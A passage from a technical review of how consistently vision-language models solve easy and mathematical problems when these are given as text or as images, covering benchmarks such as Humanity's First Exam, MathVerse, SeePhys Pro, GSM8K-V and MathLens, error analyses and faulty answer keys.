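Kelly and colleagues found that, on average over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs and half from prompts that it failed in only some runs. Random error is therefore a large part of the inconsistency at normal settings, larger than the DynaMath repetitions at temperature 0 suggest.

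The split is different for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its pass@4 and pass^4 scores are almost identical, so there can be few prompts that it solves only sometimes. It gave about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 runs, and nearly all of them must have come from around eleven prompts that it hardly ever solved. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the table, the two scores are 31 points apart. A user could remove many of its errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this would remove almost none of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

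This also weakens Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks. They base it on the models' family pass@4 scores of 99% to 100%, but a model can reach 100% by reliably solving one easy member of each family. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% even though it almost always fails about eleven of the prompts. The prompt-level scores are better evidence of what it can't do, but they can't distinguish prompts it never solves from prompts it rarely solves. A model with a 20% chance of success on a prompt would still fail six runs in a row about a quarter of the time.

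Failing one prompt is only a weak sign that a model will fail others in the same family. For the top twelve models, the correlation within families was 0.09 to 0.20. If prompts failed independently, Gemini 4 Carbon would have a family pass^4 of 77.4%, only three points below its actual score. Among the top twelve, 61% to 85% of the families with any failed run had failures on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three in all six runs.

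These correlations are far below GPT-4o's 0.56 on DynaMath, but differences between the two benchmarks would produce such a gap. DynaMath's problems range from elementary school to university level, and a model that doesn't know the method for a seed problem will fail most of its variants. The prompts in Humanity's First Exam are all supposed to be easy, so there should be few families where a model fails most variants because it doesn't know the method.

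Different models tend to fail the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. On that prompt, 78 of the 108 runs failed, compared with 11 failed runs on the other three prompts combined. Independent random errors wouldn't concentrate on one prompt like this across models from three companies, so some property of the prompt must cause the failures, such as an object that is hard to make out or a fault in the prompt itself.

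### Mostly errors of sight

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the error in one failed response for each combination of model and prompt. It attributed 73% of the wrong runs to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong runs) and miscounted objects (23%). Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses. In 16% of the failed combinations, the model went wrong on an object that was partly hidden or overlapped by another, such as keys bunched on a ring.

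When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification, it assigned the same cause in 84% of cases, and its visual share was nearly the same, at 72%. However, people only spot-checked the labels. The visual share also depends on the mix of tasks, because 58% of the prompts contain an image. It reflects weak models more than strong ones, since the six lowest-scoring models produced about two thirds of the wrong runs.

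Scores by input type support the same conclusion and don't rely on a judge. The top nine models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text and 64% to 89% on prompts with images. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of detailed image descriptions, found a related gap within single images, where 25 models were better at recognising individual facts than at getting all the essential ones right together. A geometry problem that depends on several labels likewise requires a model to read all of them correctly.

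In 8% of wrong runs, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though the prompt had changed the key condition. This resembles a memorised answer, but the category also includes cases where a model accepted a false premise, so 8% probably overstates how often models recalled an answer.

### More reasoning helps less with pictures

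Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Raising it made a large difference on symbolic tasks and usually a small one on visual tasks.

| Model | Maths and algorithms, low effort (%) | Maths and algorithms, high effort (%) | Vision, low effort (%) | Vision, high effort (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1 | 97.5 | 66.8 | 69.9 |
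| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8 | 97.5 | 81.8 | 77.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9 | 85.3 | 35.9 | 55.7 |

*Family pass^4 from Kelly and colleagues. "High" is the highest setting tested for each model.*

Averaged over all 18 models, the highest reasoning setting added almost 30 points in logical deduction, five in reading graphs and charts and two in counting objects. A chain of thought can help a model catch a slip in a calculation, but it's less useful if the model has misread the picture and is reasoning from the wrong facts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was an exception, gaining almost 20 points on vision, so extra reasoning can sometimes help a model use a picture. The settings also differ across models. "Low" meant an average of 14 tokens of reasoning for GPT-6.2 Astra and 787 for Gemini 4 Neon, as each provider counts them, which may be why Gemini 4 Neon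 lost so little.

People and models found different tasks hard. Four people attempted each of the 315 candidate seeds without a calculator or other tools. They were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on maths and algorithms (76%). On the final seeds, the models scored 83% on vision and 98% on maths and algorithms. The two sets of seeds differ, so only the order of the categories can be compared. Over 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for models.

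### How far these results carry over to mathematics

Only 19 of the 136 families in Humanity's First Exam deal with arithmetic, quantities, geometry or charts, and most of its visual tasks are about everyday objects. It's good evidence that leading models still misread simple pictures, sometimes repeatedly, but it doesn't measure how often such misreadings cause wrong answers to geometry problems. In longer problems, an early error can also carry through the later steps.

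The prompts aren't a fair sample of easy questions either. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four runs, and they used seven models to apply a similar rule to the variants. This raises the failure rate above what users would see on ordinary easy tasks. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the selection didn't target them directly, though newer models may share their predecessors' weaknesses.

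The human comparison is weaker than the benchmark's name suggests. People answered 90.8% of the final seeds correctly, even though the team had dropped every seed that fewer than three of the four raters solved. Twelve of the 18 models had a higher pass@1 over all the prompts. If human errors were independent, a person would get all four prompts in a family right only 0.908⁴ ≈ 68% of the time. Nobody measured this, because the raters saw only the seeds and answered each one once. As with DynaMath, the test shows that models are inconsistent but not that they are less consistent than people. Where their errors fall does distinguish the models.

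### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong answer key looks the same as a repeated failure on one variant. The model gives the same correct answer every time, but the grader rejects it and also marks other good models wrong on that question.

Wrong answer keys most lower the scores that require every answer to be right. If 2% of a test's variants have wrong keys, a perfect model averages 98%. Its worst-case score, if the faults are scattered, is 0.98⁴ ≈ 92% for families of four and 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% for seeds with ten variants. The loss is smaller if the faults cluster. DynaMath and Sci-ρ calculate their answers by program, and a program error that makes the keys wrong for all ten variants of a seed makes the model fail only that one seed.

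About ten wrong answer keys in ten different families would be enough to limit a perfect model to GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4%, but there are probably fewer. The team's audit removed 115 of 251 families for ambiguity, wrong answers or unfaithful variants. Afterwards, Claude Fable 5.2 judged only 3% of the wrong runs, about 170, to be possibly correct or defensible. A single wrong key could produce up to 108 such runs, six for each of the 18 models. The spatial variant that 15 models failed also seems sound, since 30 of its 108 runs matched the key.

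Older visual benchmarks contain more faults. DatologyAI's *DatBench* (2026) ran 27 small models, with 1 to 10 billion parameters, on 33 datasets and picked out the items that every model got wrong. It then gave GPT-5.2 each of these items with its official answer, and removed those that GPT-5.2 judged to be wrong, ambiguous or too low in resolution.

| Benchmark | Items | Failed by all 27 models | Removed | Removed, share of all items (%) | Judged to have a wrong key |
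|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 1,000 | 59 | 48 | 4.8 | 38 |
| MathVerse | 3,940 | 608 | 234 | 5.9 | 185 |
| MATH-Vision | 3,040 | 512 | 220 | 7.2 | 153 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3 | 256 |

*Results of the DatBench audit. MMMU-Pro contains exam questions from many subjects. An item can have more than one fault.*

The audit may have missed faulty items because it skipped any item on which even one small model matched the key, which is easy to do by luck on a multiple-choice question. The team also chose a strict rule and accepts that GPT-5.2 may have rejected some valid but specialised problems. The MATH-Vision count looks high. If 5% of the keys were wrong, a model that solved the problems correctly could hardly score above 95%, yet Kimi reported about 98% for three models with access to Python. Either GPT-5.2 rejected good items, or Kimi used a corrected key, or the models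 had learned some of the wrong answers.

Selecting questions because models fail them raises the share with wrong or disputed answers. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. About 11% of all labels were wrong, compared with 61% of labels on the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. In VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs, 19% of questions had an official answer that fewer than half of the human annotators had given. Among questions that six vision-language models all failed, this share was 66%.

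Humanity's First Exam used a much milder filter that required only one failure by one model, and people checked the prompts afterwards. Such checks seem to work. AdVQA's builders kept questions that fooled models but removed those that annotators judged invalid, and Guo found that it had fewer disputed answers than VQA v2 (10.5% against 19.2%).

Wrong answer keys can also raise the score of a model that makes the same mistake as the annotator. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, and the number of correct "yes" answers dropped significantly, so models had been getting credit for reporting objects that weren't there.

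Models still make mistakes after a benchmark's faulty questions are removed. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong in samples from fifteen benchmarks, most of them text benchmarks. They rejected 26 of 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 352 of 600 questions from VQA v2. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model errors were due to faulty questions or reference answers. But on most of the cleaned sets, no model as of January 2025 got every question right, even though many of the tasks were as simple as elementary school word problems.

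## Giving the same problem in words and in pictures

Humanity's First Exam found that models are less reliable on prompts with images than on text, but its image prompts and text prompts set different tasks. A cleaner comparison keeps the mathematics fixed and changes only whether the facts appear in the text or in the figure. In the triangle problem, for example, the question could state that angle B is 45°, or the figure could show the label and the question could leave it out. If a model solves the first version and fails the second, it can do the mathematics, and the difference between its two scores measures how much accuracy it loses when it has to get the angle from the figure.

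This reading can be wrong, because the picture sometimes leaves out information that the words gave, and the model sometimes reasons less thoroughly about one version than the other.

### Six versions of each problem in MathVerse

In visual mathematics the design goes back to MathVerse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MathVerse*, sorted the text of each problem into three kinds of information:

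- descriptions of what anyone can see in the diagram, such as which shapes it contains
- implicit properties, such as two lines being parallel
- essential conditions, such as the size of an angle, which the original diagram often doesn't show

Annotators then removed these from the text in stages and, in the later versions, wrote the essential conditions into the diagram. A sixth version has all the text and no diagram, so it belongs with the tests that withhold the image.

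| Version | Facts left in the text | GPT-4V (%) | Gemini Pro (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | all three kinds | 54.7 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| Text-lite | properties and conditions | 41.4 | 23.5 | 70.9 |
| Vision-intensive | conditions | 34.9 | 23.0 | 61.4 |
| Vision-dominant | properties | 34.4 | 22.3 | 68.3 |
| Vision-only | none, and the question is in the image too | 31.6 | 22.2 | 66.7 |

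*Final-answer accuracy on 788 MathVerse problems, from Zhang and colleagues. The people were ten college students.*

OpenAI's GPT-4V, the strongest model in the test, lost 23 points between the first version and the last, while the students lost 4.5. More than half of GPT-4V's loss came at the first step, where the annotators only deleted sentences that repeated the diagram. The students lost 0.3 points at that step, so the diagram did contain the deleted information, and GPT-4V had been relying on the sentences for it.

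The vision-intensive version is weaker evidence, because the students lost more points on it than GPT-4V did (9.5 versus 6.5, compared with text-lite). Two lines that look parallel in a drawing may not be, so deleting the statement that they are parallel can remove a fact that any solver needs. Moving the measurements into the diagram is a fairer test. GPT-4V lost 7.0 points on that version, and the students lost 2.6.

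### The same design with physics problems and newer models

Models have since scored above 80% on MathVerse. *SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to harder material, 1,000 physics problems that annotators prepared at four levels. The first level is all text. The second moves the structure, such as the layout of a circuit, into a figure, and the third adds the values and labels to the figure. The fourth puts everything, including a handwritten question, into one image.

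| | Text only (%) | Structure drawn (%) | Values drawn too (%) | All in one image (%) | All four right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 49.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
| Average of 15 models | 49.2 | 46.1 | 38.7 | 35.8 | 21.4 |

*Scores from Xiang and colleagues. The people (100 Chinese high-school students), Gemini and Claude had a set of 200 problems, and GPT-5.4 had the other 800.*

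The students did slightly better with the pictures than without them, so the pictures can't have left out much of what the text contained. The models' scores fell most, by 7.4 points on average, when the values moved into the figure. The models had more trouble working out which resistor a number belongs to than seeing that a circuit has two branches.

The last column gives worst-case accuracy, the share of problems answered correctly in all four forms. Unusually, students took the test too. They scored 49%, which is 91% of their accuracy on their weakest form, while Gemini scored 47%, which is only 71% of its own weakest-form accuracy. Gemini was better at physics than the students but less consistent. The students' figure would be too high, though, if the same person saw a problem more than once and remembered the answer.

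Xiang and colleagues also did an analysis restricted to problems that a model had solved in text. GPT-5.4 solved 64.8% of these when everything was in the image, which they take as proof that models fail on problems they have already shown they can solve. Some of these failures are probably random, since Qwen3.5-9B failed a quarter of the problems it had solved in text when the structure moved into the figure, even though its overall accuracy rose from 30.3% to 47.8%. A second run of the text version would have shown how many such failures occur without any change in format.

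Describing the figure in text first recovers much of the lost accuracy. *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (2026), the report on the winning entry in a contest on this benchmark, varied only how its system handled the image. On problems given entirely as one image, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 71.0% when the system converted the figure to text and then solved the problem without the image. A model could extract the facts from the image, but it made less use of them when it had to read and solve at the same time.

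### Typed text and pictures of text

Printing the question as an image is the easiest way to make sure that a picture contains the same facts. The only extra work is transcription, and researchers can check that separately. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each model answered from typed text, from an image of the text, and from its own typed transcription of the image. The drop then splits into two parts:

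text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

The first bracket is the loss from misreading the image, and the second is the loss from working directly from the image instead of a transcription. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% on the text, 76.4% on its own transcription of the image and 70.9% on the image itself. Misreading therefore caused no measurable loss (−0.9 points), while working from the image lowered the score by 5.5 points. Across four small models, the total drop from text to image averaged 7.2 points.

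Lau and colleagues also report that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on the images came with a correct transcription. This is weaker evidence than the recovery after transcription. The model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly, so most of its wrong answers would be on those problems whatever the cause. It also got about 122 problems wrong from typed text, compared with 144 from images.

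Some models lose accuracy partly because they hardly reason when the question arrives as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 93.6% on typed text to 30.7% on images. Its answers shrank from an average of 617 characters to 32, which is too short to show any working. When it transcribed the image first and then solved the transcribed text in a separate step, it scored 94.8%.

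The prompt matters as much as the image for some of these models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the instruction and the problem were both in the image, but 4.5% when the instruction was typed and only the problem was in the image, even though the problem was no harder to read. Pixtral-12B scored 3.8% on typed text and 75.9% when told to transcribe an image and then solve it. Gaps like these largely measure whether a prompt gets the model to work step by step. GPT-5.2 scored about the same on typed text (95.8%) and on images (96.5%). Short answers don't fully explain the gaps, however, since Lau and colleagues checked for differences in answer length and still found a gap.

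The studies disagree about how much the look of the text matters. In *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025), van Sprang, Samson and colleagues tested 15 models and found that none answered consistently across text and images, even after controlling for transcription errors. Colour and resolution affected the results, but the font didn't. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font shifted accuracy by up to 38 points. A handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, although two models tested on transcribing it got at most about 6% of the words wrong. They suggest that the studies differ because theirs measures accuracy and the earlier one measures agreement between answers. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), large, clean print almost closed the gap between text and images.

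Newer models still score lower when problems are given as pictures instead of typed text. In Lau and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.6 Flash dropped from 95.9% to 93.8% on MATH-500, and Qwen3.6-27B from 97.0% to 94.2%. The drops were larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Gemini fell from 82.0% to 77.8% and Qwen from 73.9% to 65.6%. MATH-500 may be too easy to show the full effect, since the typed scores are already close to 100%.

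### School problems as picture stories in GSM8K-V

A picture of printed text still shows every number as a numeral. *TokenSwap* (2026) instead replaces phrases in 73 GSM8K questions with small pictures, about six per question. Every model did worse, and weaker models such as Qwen3-VL declined the most. *GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) converts all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set entirely into short picture stories, in which a model has to count objects, read clocks and price lists, and work out what people are doing.

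GPT-4.1 broke each problem into facts, each with an object, a value and a role in the story. It spread the facts over several scenes, put the question alone in the last one, and wrote a description of each scene. The image generator GPT-Image-1 then drew all 5,343 scenes. Two annotators checked each problem and sent faulty pictures back for redrawing. Some scenes contain distractors, such as the prices of things that nobody buys.

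In one of the text problems, Violetta has $20 and needs crayons in five colours. Each crayon costs $2, and the question is how much change she will get. The answer is $20 − 5 × $2 = $10. In the picture version, the first scene shows a price list with a crayon at $2, an eraser at $1 and a pencil at $1.50. In the second, Violetta asks for a group of crayons, with a backpack on the counter beside them. The third shows a $20 bill, and in the last she asks how much change she will get "after buying these crayons". The number 5 doesn't appear in any scene, so the model has to count the crayons. It also has to ignore the backpack and the other prices, and work out that she is buying one crayon of each colour shown.

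On the text, 20 of the 24 models in the main results scored above 90%. On the pictures, no model reached 60%.

| | Text (%) | Pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7 | 59.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.8 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.2 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking mode | 95.3 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 95.0 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 29.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.7 | 10.8 |

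*Selected scores from Yuan and colleagues, whose later results include models from 2026.*

GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so its score is weak evidence of what it can do. More reasoning might not have helped much, though, since Qwen3.5-122B gained only two points from its thinking mode.

Gemini 3 Pro did best on signs and icons (66.2%) and worst on a mixed category that includes counting (54.3%). Its next lowest scores were on ratios and percentages (56.5%) and problems about time (57.3%). It was also furthest behind people on the mixed category, where they scored 93.3%. GPT-4o scored 41.9% on signs but only about 22% on ratios and on the mixed category. The text scores aren't split by category, so some of these problems may also be harder in words, but overall text scores are near 95%, so any such effect is probably small.

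Yuan and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B sort the failures by cause and checked its categories by hand. Of Gemini 3 Pro's failures, 53.2% came from not inferring something the pictures implied, 42.8% from misreading something they showed directly, and 4.0% from errors in the equations or arithmetic. GPT-4o's failures came slightly more often from misreadings than from failed inferences.

Gemini 2.5 Pro misread a scene that shows eight eggs in a nest. The farmer says there are eight more each day. She uses seven and sells the rest at $2 each, which makes (16 − 7) × 2 = $18. The model counted seven eggs in the nest and answered $16. Another problem led to a failed inference. Beck has five apples, eats two and gets three from Boris, who started with 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o counted the apples correctly but ignored the eating, so they answered that Beck had eight apples instead of six.

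### How much of the drop comes from seeing

Yuan and colleagues' control experiments don't support their conclusion that the drop comes only from a failure of visual perception. They base this conclusion on the text and the pictures having exactly the same meaning.

| What the model received | GPT-4o (%) | GLM-4.5V (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 94.9 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
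| Written scene descriptions, no pictures | 55.1 | 45.0 | 47.3 |
| Pictures and a transcription of their text | 33.1 | 32.2 | 24.3 |
| Pictures | 29.6 | 28.3 | 21.9 |
| Transcription alone | 12.0 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

*Results of the GSM8K-V control runs.*

The image generator worked from these scene descriptions. A model that receives the descriptions doesn't have to interpret any images, yet GPT-4o still lost 40 of the 65 points that separate the original text from the pictures. The share was higher for the other two models, at 65% to 73%. Most of the drop therefore appears when the problem is rewritten as a series of scenes, before there is any image to misread. The remaining 17 to 25 points are closer to a measure of how much the models lose by having to interpret images.

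This still leaves open whether the scenes lack facts or the models fail to infer them. A description may list a girl, a table and some apples without saying that she ate two. The human score of 91% suggests that most of the pictures contain enough information to solve the problem, but that score depends on the conditions under which it was obtained. The annotators who checked the pictures could see the original questions, so they already knew what each picture was supposed to mean.

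A few pictures look ambiguous. In one problem, a rug is 5 feet wider than a 3-foot chair, and a couch is 2 feet longer than twice the rug's width, so the couch is 2 × 8 + 2 = 18 feet long. The drawing shows the couch with two rugs and marks of 2 feet. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated that the rugs measure 16 feet together, but it treated the marks as gaps at both ends and subtracted them, which gave 12. Yuan and colleagues call this a failure to understand the scope of the measurement, but it could equally be a reasonable reading of an unclear drawing.

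They also varied the drawings. On a smaller sample, Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same with scenes drawn by GPT-Image-1 (57.0%) and by Nano Banana 2 (58.7%), another good generator. It scored 13.2% with pictures from Midjourney v7, which kept characters and details less consistent. Poor drawings can clearly cause a large drop by themselves, so the agreement between the two better generators is reassuring but not conclusive. Cartoon and realistic styles gave similar results, and stating the question in words helped most models only slightly. On problems that depend on the order of the scenes, shuffling them cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 25.1% to 11.4%, so it was at least using the sequence.

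The text version of a problem can also be a poor baseline. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compares graphs of functions with their formulas rather than with program code, because a model that is better at code than at prose would otherwise seem to have trouble with images. Benchmarks such as MathLens avoid some of these difficulties by adding separate tests of reading.

### Results from the second half of 2026

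Among comparisons of this kind that use real figures, *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models. It gave seven models long competition-level chemistry problems, once with the figures and once with written descriptions of them. Solutions could earn partial credit, so the scores are shares of the available marks.

| Model | Figures (%) | Descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 61.5 |
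| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 29.3 | 36.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.5 | 34.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2 | 29.8 |

*Scores on whole problems in ChemArgus, from Guo and colleagues.*

Four models scored about seven points lower with the figures than with the descriptions, and the other three scored about the same with either. The descriptions may not match the figures exactly. GLM-5.2, a text-only model, scored 23.5% with the descriptions but 52.0% when it could query a separate image-reading model about the figures, which suggests that the descriptions leave out relevant information. But the descriptions may also make the problems easier, because they were written to include what a competent reader would extract, whereas a model given a figure normally has to choose the relevant facts itself.

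Claude Opus 5 scored lower with the figures than with the descriptions only when it had to carry its own results from one part of the problem to the next. When it answered one part at a time and received the correct result of the previous part, it scored 64.9% with the figures and 61.7% with the descriptions.

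## Testing reading, reasoning and their combination separately

A model that scores lower with a figure than with words may be misreading the figure, or it may be failing to use facts it did read. The two versions may also contain different information. In the text-only version of one MathVerse problem, line EF crosses the parallel lines AB and CD, angle 1 is 50°, and the task is to find angle 2. Without the figure, nobody can tell where the two angles are, so the answer could be 50° or 130°. Chung and colleagues use this problem to show why they built MathLens, in which the figure, the words and a set of reading questions all come from one list of facts.

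### One list of facts, several tests

Researchers at Microsoft Research, Yonsei University and Seoul National University first released MathLens in October 2025. Its 926 geometry problems come from FormalGeo-7K, a collection that records each problem as formal facts ("A, B and C lie on one line") and a goal, such as an angle to calculate. From each list of facts the team produced:

- a diagram, for which a program turns the facts into equations, looks for coordinates that satisfy them all and draws the result
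- a text description with one template sentence per fact
- a question that leaves out every fact the diagram shows, so that the model needs the diagram or the description
- about seven reading questions, called probes, each of which tests a single fact and offers two options

Each problem has eight diagrams: the original from the source, the program's plain redrawing, and six altered redrawings. The team checked the drawings by hand and dropped any problem with an unusable diagram. Some drawings are deliberately not to scale, so that a model can't estimate the answer from the diagram's appearance. For example, an obtuse angle may look acute.

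### The four kinds of error

The triangle problem from the start, with angles of 45° and 35° and equal segments AD and DC, illustrates the scheme. One probe would be whether the 45° angle is ABD or BAD. Another would be whether AD is equal to DC or to AC. The model answers the probes and tries to solve the problem twice, once from the text description and once from the diagram. If it fails with the diagram, its results on the probes and the text version determine the category of the failure.

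| Probes | From text | From diagram | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one wrong | wrong | wrong | perception and reasoning |
| at least one wrong | right | wrong | perception |
| all right | wrong | wrong | reasoning |
| all right | right | wrong | integration |

Suppose the model answers 80° from the diagram but gets the correct answer, 50°, from the text. This is a perception error if the model also wrongly reports that AD equals AC, and an integration error if it answers every probe correctly.

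For problem k, let Pₖ be 1 if the model passes all the probes, Tₖ be 1 if it solves the text version and Dₖ be 1 if it solves the diagram version, with 0 for a failure in each case. Over N problems,

integration error rate = (1/N) Σₖ Pₖ Tₖ (1 − Dₖ)

The paper shows a reasoning error by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In a circle with centre D, angle BDC is 170°, and A is another point on the circle. Angle CAB is half of angle BDC, or 85°. The model read the 170° correctly but subtracted it from 180°, treated the remaining 10° as the arc and answered 5°. VL-Rethinker-72B, which is the same model trained further with reinforcement learning, answered 85°.

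This classification is automatic and applies the same rules to every model, unlike the hand-sorted errors in DynaMath. But it is based on what the model can do with a problem's parts, not on the chain of thought behind the wrong answer, so it doesn't always identify the cause of the failure. For example, if a model fails a probe about one fact and then gets the full problem wrong because of bad arithmetic, the failure is still classified as a perception error.

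### How often models fail only with the diagram

Chung and colleagues chart the four categories for every model. The accuracy scores alone set a lower limit on the combined share of two of them, perception errors and integration errors. If a model solves a share T of the problems from text and a smaller share D from diagrams, then it must fail with the diagram on at least a share T − D of the problems that it solves from text. All of these failures are perception or integration errors.

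| Model (2024–2025) | Single facts read (%) | Solved from text (%) | Solved from redrawn diagram (%) | Perception plus integration errors, at least (% of problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64 | 38.9 | 33.2 | 5.7 |
| OVR-7B | 76 | 70.4 | 43.7 | 26.7 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 84 | 69.2 | 59.9 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75 | 52.9 | 41.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 49.1 | 39.1 | 10.0 |
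| OpenAI o3 | 96 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 95 | 82.3 | 72.7 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 90 | 84.1 | 64.4 | 19.7 |

*Selected results from Chung and colleagues. The reading score is the plain average over ten types of fact, and a blind guess would score 50%. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.*

For Claude Sonnet 4, these two categories make up more than half of all errors (19.7 of 35.6 points). For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the lower limit is only a twelfth of its errors, because it solved few problems even from text. The text version isn't always easier. GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, the starting point for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, solved 44.7% of the problems from diagrams and 40.0% from text.

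Reading errors alone could explain gaps of this size, even in a model that reads single facts very well. If o3 reads each fact correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all seven facts of a problem correctly about 74% of the time. Multiplying that by its 74.5% accuracy on text predicts about 55% accuracy with the diagram, below the 61.4% it achieved. Integration errors therefore aren't needed to explain the overall scores, and evidence for them has to come from comparing the three results problem by problem.

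### What different kinds of training changed

Most of the comparisons use open models that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in different ways. The comparisons can therefore show which abilities changed after each stage of training.

| Model and stage of training | Single facts read (%) | Text (%) | Original diagram (%) | Redrawn diagram (%) | Consistency rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
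| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting point) | 64 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 33.2 | 31.0 |
| VL-Rethinker: reinforcement learning | 67 | 41.1 | 37.6 | 35.7 | 37.3 |
| R1-ShareVL: reinforcement learning | 71 | 42.1 | 36.7 | 35.4 | 41.3 |
| R1-Onevision: fine-tuning on images and text | 59 | 36.7 | 35.4 | 29.8 | 24.0 |
| R1-Onevision: then reinforcement learning | 64 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 28.5 |
| Vision-R1: fine-tuning on images and text | 62 | 35.2 | 34.3 | 26.8 | 21.1 |
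| Vision-R1: then reinforcement learning | 68 | 48.6 | 44.5 | 36.0 | 39.4 |
| Revisual-R1: fine-tuning on text alone | 70 | 62.3 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 41.0 |
| Revisual-R1: then reinforcement learning | 77 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| OVR: fine-tuning on text alone | 73 | 66.2 | 46.7 | 38.7 | 42.9 |
| OVR: then reinforcement learning | 76 | 70.4 | 49.8 | 43.7 | 49.9 |

*Scores from Chung and colleagues, with reading averaged as above. The consistency rate measures agreement between answers to different drawings of one problem.*

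Reinforcement learning on images raised the reading score in all six cases, by three to seven points. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, also argue that it improves vision. But *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) says it is unclear whether such training teaches models to use visual information.

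On the full problems with redrawn diagrams, reinforcement learning added two to three points when it was the only extra training, and five to seven after fine-tuning on text. After fine-tuning on images and text, it added two points to R1-Onevision's score and nine to Vision-R1's, but most of that only recovered what the two models had lost in fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on text alone raised reading scores by about seven points for Revisual-R1 and ten for OVR. OVR rose from 49% to 80% on parallel lines and from 68% to 86% on angle sizes, but both models stayed at 57% on segments of equal length. Chung and colleagues suggest that such facts are hard to read because the marks that show them are far apart in the drawing, like the tick marks on AD and DC. The scores for equal lengths and equal angles seem to rest on only 68 and 26 probes respectively, since every reported percentage corresponds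 to a whole number out of those totals.

Chung and colleagues suggest that training on text could improve reading through self-correction. In one printed response, Revisual-R1 first makes the same misreading as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then goes back, identifies the missed detail and solves the problem. Such reflection was more common on items that the model got right only after training than on items that it had always got right. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the newly solved items are probably harder, and a model may reflect more on hard items whether or not reflection helps.

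Some of the improvement may also come from learned expectations about geometry figures rather than better perception. In one printed response, the model picks out three points on a line partly because that layout "aligns with typical geometric setups". A model that has learned what such figures usually look like can pass a two-option probe without detecting the detail being tested.

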